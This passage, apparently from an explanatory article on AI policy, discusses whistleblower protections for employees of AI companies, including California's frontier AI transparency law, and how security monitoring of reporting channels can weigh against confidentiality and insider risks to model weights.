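Laws can reduce that dependence. Whistleblower protections often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary safety policy may not be illegal. Anthropic has therefore proposed making it unlawful for an AI company to lie about whether it follows its own policy, so that existing protections would apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes a similar ban. It also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report dangers to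 the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Those recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR, so the Act may offer little help in a dispute like Korbak's.

Monitoring can undermine even a well-designed reporting channel. If the security team can see who opened the complaints page or wrote to a regulator, employees may reasonably doubt that their reports are confidential. A company could keep those records from managers and require approval from someone independent before anyone searches them. The security team then couldn't freely watch this small area, and an insider might try to exploit that. The risk is easier to accept if the channel can carry a written complaint but not a file the size of a model's weights.
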